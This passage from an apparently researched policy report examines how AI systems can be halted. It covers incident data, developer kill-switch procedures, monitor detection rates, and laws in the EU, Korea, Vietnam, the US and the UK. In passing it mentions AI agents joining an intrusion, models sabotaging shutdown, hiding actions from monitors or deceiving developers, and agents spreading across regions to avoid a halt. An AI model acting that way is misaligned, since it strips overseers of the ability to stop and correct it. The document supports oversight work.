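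It is also unclear what counts as a stop. Perez includes Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after the fatal crash of 2018. He excludes a Californian shopping mall's decision to take its security robots out of service in 2016, within days of one running into a small child, because the harm was already over, but the harm was over in Uber's case too. He classes Robodebt as a court-ordered stop, although the government had given up income averaging before the court ruled.

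Finally, the database contains only publicly reported harms. If an engineer at a bank halts a faulty agent before any customer notices, the incident will probably never appear in it. The 80 percent is a share of known incidents, and people may well stop a much larger share of all faults in time than the database suggests.

### What developers have promised

The most common kind of stop in Perez's data was a company's own decision, so developers' commitments matter. The published safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI deal with delaying a model's development or release, but Perez found that none of them provides for halting a model that is already running. Microsoft's general standard for responsible AI comes closer. It calls for developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every user, but it doesn't require them to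 build the ability to do so.

Some companies have emergency procedures outside these frameworks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how OpenAI changed its procedure after the Hugging Face intrusion. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

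This rule is well designed because doubt leads to a pause. Under it, Knight Capital's engineers would have had to halt their program after 30 of its 45 minutes, which would still have been too slow. OpenAI eventually wants to make the shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that halts AI agents by blocking the passwords and keys they need. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. MuleSoft claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, which is plausible for services that check those credentials.

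All of these procedures begin when a person or a system notices the problem. Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI, and tested its monitor on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor caught 8 attacks every time, never caught 20, and caught the other 12 in some runs but not others, so its average detection rate per run was between 23 and 47 percent. Axios reports that it caught 50 percent of malicious behaviour, but that figure counts an attack as caught if the monitor detected it at least once.

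OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. That warning would have made a great difference, but the company tested the monitor on an attack it already knew about, and the next attack may look different.

### Laws that require a stop

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and corporate policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots. Counting those as one gives seven out of 28, which is still few.

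Only three of the seven apply to a running AI system. The others restrict a service or a licence. Chinese regulators, for instance, can order a company to suspend a chatbot service if the company refuses to correct a breach. California requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the label that marks content as AI-generated.

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and halt it in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or decide whether to reclaim welfare benefits.

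For high-risk work, this would rule out versions A and B, since neither gives a person a way to halt the agent. The article doesn't require that the agent be able to halt itself, so an agent with a stop button could comply even if it had no permitted way to hold a case. The article probably wouldn't cover the shop's own agent, because paying refunds isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The Act doesn't define a safe state or tell the overseer when to press the stop button, and no public authority may order anyone to press it. Under Article 26(5), a company using a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. But the developer writes the instructions, and the company usually can't inspect the model, so it may be the last to learn of the risk. National authorities can order a developer to withdraw or recall a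 dangerous system, and may give it up to 15 working days to comply.

Neither article applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

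Under Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. This is one of the few powers in Perez's survey that depend on danger rather than a breach of the rules.

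However, the law only lets the science minister recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown. A company without one might well have good cause not to comply. The law also doesn't say which agency should act first. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. It also funds research into how an emergency shutdown could work, which suggests that the question is still unsettled.

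Perez considers Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national laws in assigning responsibility for stopping a system. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. A state agency can also order a suspension or recall, whether or not the company has acted. Systems already in use have a year to comply, or eighteen months in healthcare, education and finance, but the authorities can halt one sooner if they determine that it could cause serious harm.

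No American law on AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. California requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls, and New York will do so from January 2027. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. Neither law specifies what the recipient should do with the report.

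The PAUSE Act, a California bill that didn't become law, would have gone further for companion chatbots. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had read the exchange.

### Two proposals for emergency powers

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Congress had not passed it by early October.

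According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, are offered to outside users, and earn the company at least $500 million a year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that one of several kinds of incident had happened. These include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct.

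The order would have to be proportionate, so the secretary might first limit access or computing power. The company would carry out the order itself, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had done so. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but Perez notes that the order would remain in force meanwhile. A company that broke the law could face fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

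The bill would create an authorised stop and specify who may use it, under what condition, and what graded results may follow. It would also be the first American law to give a public authority power over a running AI system. But Perez points out that an order would have no time limit and no conditions for switching the system back on.

The bill also might not have helped in July. The secretary would have had to send the order to a developer, and for several days nobody knew which one. Moreover, Reason describes the models involved as experimental. A model still in testing earns no revenue and has no outside users, so on Anadolu's account of the thresholds, the bill might not cover it.

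Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion, and the July case supports him. He also expects companies to do the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. That could happen, but a legal minimum would still add something, because the leading developers' frameworks don't cover halting a running model.

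California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. SB 1047 would have made developers consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act deals with that risk partly by letting the government require companies to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

British Members of Parliament have tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers create a last-resort power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. The trade-press article *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, from A-Team Insight, reported that the government had not endorsed the amendment and the House had not yet considered it.

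Letting a minister act against a data centre would fill a gap, because Perez found no law in force that covers the servers on which AI systems run. The minister could act without first identifying the developer. But A-Team Insight points out that a service spread over several regions may move its traffic elsewhere. Closing the building could also interrupt unrelated customers' services, including trading and payment systems. The power would work best against a system that runs in one place, but a capable agent trying to avoid a halt would have good reason to run in several.

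### Trading, weapons and smart contracts

Some older rules are more precise about stopping than any of the AI laws. Under the EU's Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". At all times, the firm's compliance staff must either have direct access to it or be able to reach someone who does.

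The European rule lets the firm decide what counts as an emergency but requires that somebody be able to act on that decision, and Knight Capital had nobody in that position.

Stopping can also do harm, so EU law requires a firm whose algorithms act as a market maker to keep offering prices for an agreed part of the trading day, except in exceptional circumstances. This limits the kind of withdrawal that worsened the 2010 flash crash. The firm must still have a kill function for emergencies.

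Unlike the EU's stop-button rule, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, sets a condition under which a system must halt itself. Under the version issued in January 2023, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask its operator before continuing. The directive also calls for clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off. But it is an internal policy, so the department can change it without going to Congress.

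The EU's Data Act applies a similar idea to smart contracts. Article 36 requires a way to end a contract's execution, including internal functions that can stop or reset it, so a fully immutable contract can't comply. But the article covers only contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements, so it wouldn't have applied to an investment scheme like The DAO. It took effect in September 2025, and two months later the European Commission proposed deleting it.
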